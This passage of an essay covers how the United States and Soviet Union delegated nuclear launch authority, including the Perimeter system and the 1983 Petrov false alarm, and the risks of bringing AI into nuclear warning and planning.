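Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that the instructions would leak, and that allies would respond by restricting American nuclear weapons or expelling American troops. The instructions stayed secret until the early 1980s, and parts remain classified. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* gives the condition that a nuclear attack has occurred and nobody can reach the Joint Chiefs, but the government has removed the words that follow. Some form of advance authority lasted until at least the mid-1980s, according to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993).

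### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

The Soviet system, called Perimeter, relied more on machinery. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart, which looked like an ordinary test. Blair, a former American missile launch officer, later learned from Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter that it was an exercise of the system. He described how it would work in a war:

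1. The General Staff, the top military command, sends a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Equipment at the station detects whether it has lost contact with the General Staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both have happened, the station sends a launch order to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order.
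5. The nuclear missiles launch without any action by their own crews.

The dispute is over whether a person had to decide anything at the third step. Blair wrote that the station needed only a small team to carry out mechanical procedures. Korobushin said in December 1992 that sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the launch, with "no need for anyone to push a button". He said the system was off and that leaders would switch it on only in a crisis.

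Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that it "was never realized". In his account, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. This contradicts Korobushin's own description of the trigger as working.

A 1985 document supports Surikov. In it, Oleg Belyakov, the party official in charge of military industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". He would have had little reason to complain if the system already existed. The proposal included notifying the enemy when the system was on, since a secret system would deter nobody. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), which describes the document, concludes that the Soviet Union never built such a system and that Perimeter only carries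 orders.

Podvig nonetheless accepts that nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve command post had. RAND, an American research organisation, classes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time orders from national leaders. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes an account in which the decision passes to one man in a hidden bunker. The difference may be small in practice, because an officer under orders to launch once he has permission, has lost contact with Moscow and has detected nuclear explosions would decide little more than a machine would.

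Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who knew their forces would retaliate after their deaths had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The system apparently still exists. Warrior Maven's *This might be Russia's scariest doomsday weapon* quotes the Russian general Viktor Yesin saying it works and Russia has improved it.

### Custody, locks and a shared idea

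Soviet leaders at first kept control of nuclear weapons by withholding warheads from the armed forces. Civilian industry stored the weapons until 1958, when a special directorate of the defence ministry took over. Soviet bombers apparently never patrolled with nuclear weapons, and early missiles were on duty without warheads. The exception was the navy, where the crews of ships and submarines took custody of the weapons they carried to sea.

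This method stopped working for land-based missiles in the late 1960s, when the military began keeping them armed in silos. Soviet engineers instead designed the command system so that it physically could not pass on a launch order in peacetime. National leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which connected the system but did not order a launch. Podvig considers it almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone.

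Soviet leaders also seem to have found the decision to launch frightening. In a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. He trembled when asked to push a button, and checked that it was "definitely an exercise", according to a general quoted in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

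The United States kept many weapons on allied soil and in 1962 began fitting those in Europe with coded locks, known as permissive action links. A locked weapon will not arm until someone enters a code held higher up the chain of command. The locks protected better against a rogue junior officer than against the high command. Blair wrote that both militaries held all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack, although the public believed that only the presidents had them. American missile submarines had no such locks during the Cold War.

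American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech, apparently hoping the Soviet government would adopt something similar. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have hit American cities, so better Soviet locks made Americans safer, and officials could explain the idea without giving away a design. It is unclear whether the speech had any effect. Soviet weapons did get blocking devices, but Podvig dates them to long after the early years of Soviet deployment.

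Rivals would be less likely to give each other this kind of help with autonomous weapons. A navy does not want its rival's software to start a war by mistake, but it may be pleased if the rival's approvals are slow.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, in service for only nine months, reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The software classified this as a missile attack and automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff.

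Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. His crew had checked the equipment and programs and found no fault, but the visual picture from the satellites didn't show a launch. He reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the new system was unreliable. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

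Invented figures can illustrate how much Petrov's reasoning contributed. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system raised a false alarm on one night in 100. About one alarm in 1,000 would then be real. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with a handful of missiles, while nearly all false alarms looked like that, the chance that an alarm showing a handful of missiles was real would fall back to about 1 in 100,000.

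A programmer could write these estimates into software. But Petrov doubted the 1983 software, even though it had passed its own checks, because of what he knew about politics, war plans and the system's record.

Podvig considers popular accounts exaggerated when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. He thinks officers higher up would probably have recognised the mistake, and he finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm. Even if it had, it would at most have sent the preliminary command. By his account, Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their territory before ordering a launch.

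Korobushin's description is less reassuring, since he said his control system was designed to launch before American missiles landed. But he also said that an attack counted as confirmed only when radar had tracked the missiles, and that night there were no missiles for radar to track.

In the mid-1970s a fault sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. But if officers had been as sceptical of a genuine order, few of the missiles would have been ready.

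### Restraint, self-interest or luck

Both superpowers kept people in the launch decision, but each knew too little about the other's arrangements to have made its own restraint depend on them. Eisenhower hid his instructions even from allies. The Soviet government didn't try to explain its procedures to Washington, and when it promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, Americans were sceptical. As late as 1993, The Independent reported that specialists thought Blair's account of Perimeter unlikely but not impossible.

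Self-interest is a better explanation. Eisenhower tightened his instructions because he feared accidents and overconfident commanders. If Surikov is right, a Soviet marshal rejected the automatic trigger on a Soviet general's advice. Both governments seem to have thought full automation too dangerous whatever the other did, so neither had to trust the other to hold back, as players in a stag hunt must.

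But the same self-interest led both sides to partly delegate launch decisions. How easily the rival's weapons could kill the leadership mattered more than how much the rival delegated. Korobushin traced Soviet fears to the growing number of American missiles and warheads, and Kataev traced them to the Pershing II. Agreements that keep such weapons at a distance may therefore do more to keep people in control of a launch than a promise about software.

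Luck may also have played a part. The record of Soviet accidents comes mostly from memoirs and interviews, and nobody can know how a false alarm during a war would have ended. Podvig lists the warning systems' poor reliability among the factors that reduced the danger, because operators had learned to distrust them. More reliable software would raise fewer false alarms, but officers would be more likely to believe the remaining ones.

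The men who built the Soviet system don't agree on how it would have been used. Surikov said that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis. Korobushin said that nobody on his side was capable of starting a nuclear war and that his forces had prepared only to retaliate. In 1983, an American analyst had little hope of settling the question from outside.

### AI in warning and planning

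AI could weaken human control even if a person makes the final decision, and the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi would allow this. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was more worried about AI in the systems around them. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them.

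An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about a rival's submarines. The summary goes into an assessment and then a briefing, and the president decides without knowing that a model helped to write it. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. He also warns that a rival could be alarmed just by believing that a state was handing nuclear decisions to AI.

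The military's use of AI has grown since he wrote. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes this as evidence that AI is spreading faster than the rules for it. But the commander was describing the analysis of large data streams, so the statement doesn't show that AI has entered the launch process.

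Merging data from different warning sources could remove a useful safeguard. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made displays at some American command centres show submarine-launched missiles on the way. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) explains that officers at these centres had two sets of displays, one with analysis from NORAD, the North American air defence command, and the other with data straight from satellites and radars. When they compared the two, the direct data showed no attack. An AI system that combined everything into one convincing picture would leave an officer with nothing to compare it with.

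AI could also narrow the president's choices. Kimball describes software that responds to a confirmed attack by offering the president a menu of strikes. A president with 12 minutes to decide would probably choose from the menu and be unlikely to think of options missing from it, such as waiting. Automation bias would make this worse.

In *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Mennesson and Harjani (2025) warn that software trained on scarce nuclear data could mistake space debris or a routine rocket launch for an attack. They find that the United States and China are both opaque about how they use AI in nuclear command, and think it unrealistic to expect the two to agree on limits soon.

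A government could still protect itself without an agreement. Kimball proposes keeping warning software physically disconnected from launch authority and banning AI from choosing nuclear targets. The Soviet preliminary command was a similar barrier. Such a barrier would stop software from launching a missile but not from misleading the person who can. The best protection against that is time to wait for proof, so Kimball also wants nuclear states to stop planning for prompt retaliation. Russia's published doctrine moved the other way in 2020, when it began allowing a nuclear response to reliable data on a ballistic missile launch, though Podvig thinks the wording may be meant partly to keep enemies guessing.

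Waiting is safe only if enough weapons survive an attack. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed about 15% of mobile launchers would survive and could destroy 80 targets in the United States. If AI helped an enemy find the launchers, as Shanahan fears, and only 3% survived, the survivors could destroy about 16 targets at the same rate. A government that expected so few to survive would have a strong reason to launch on warning, or to have a machine do so.
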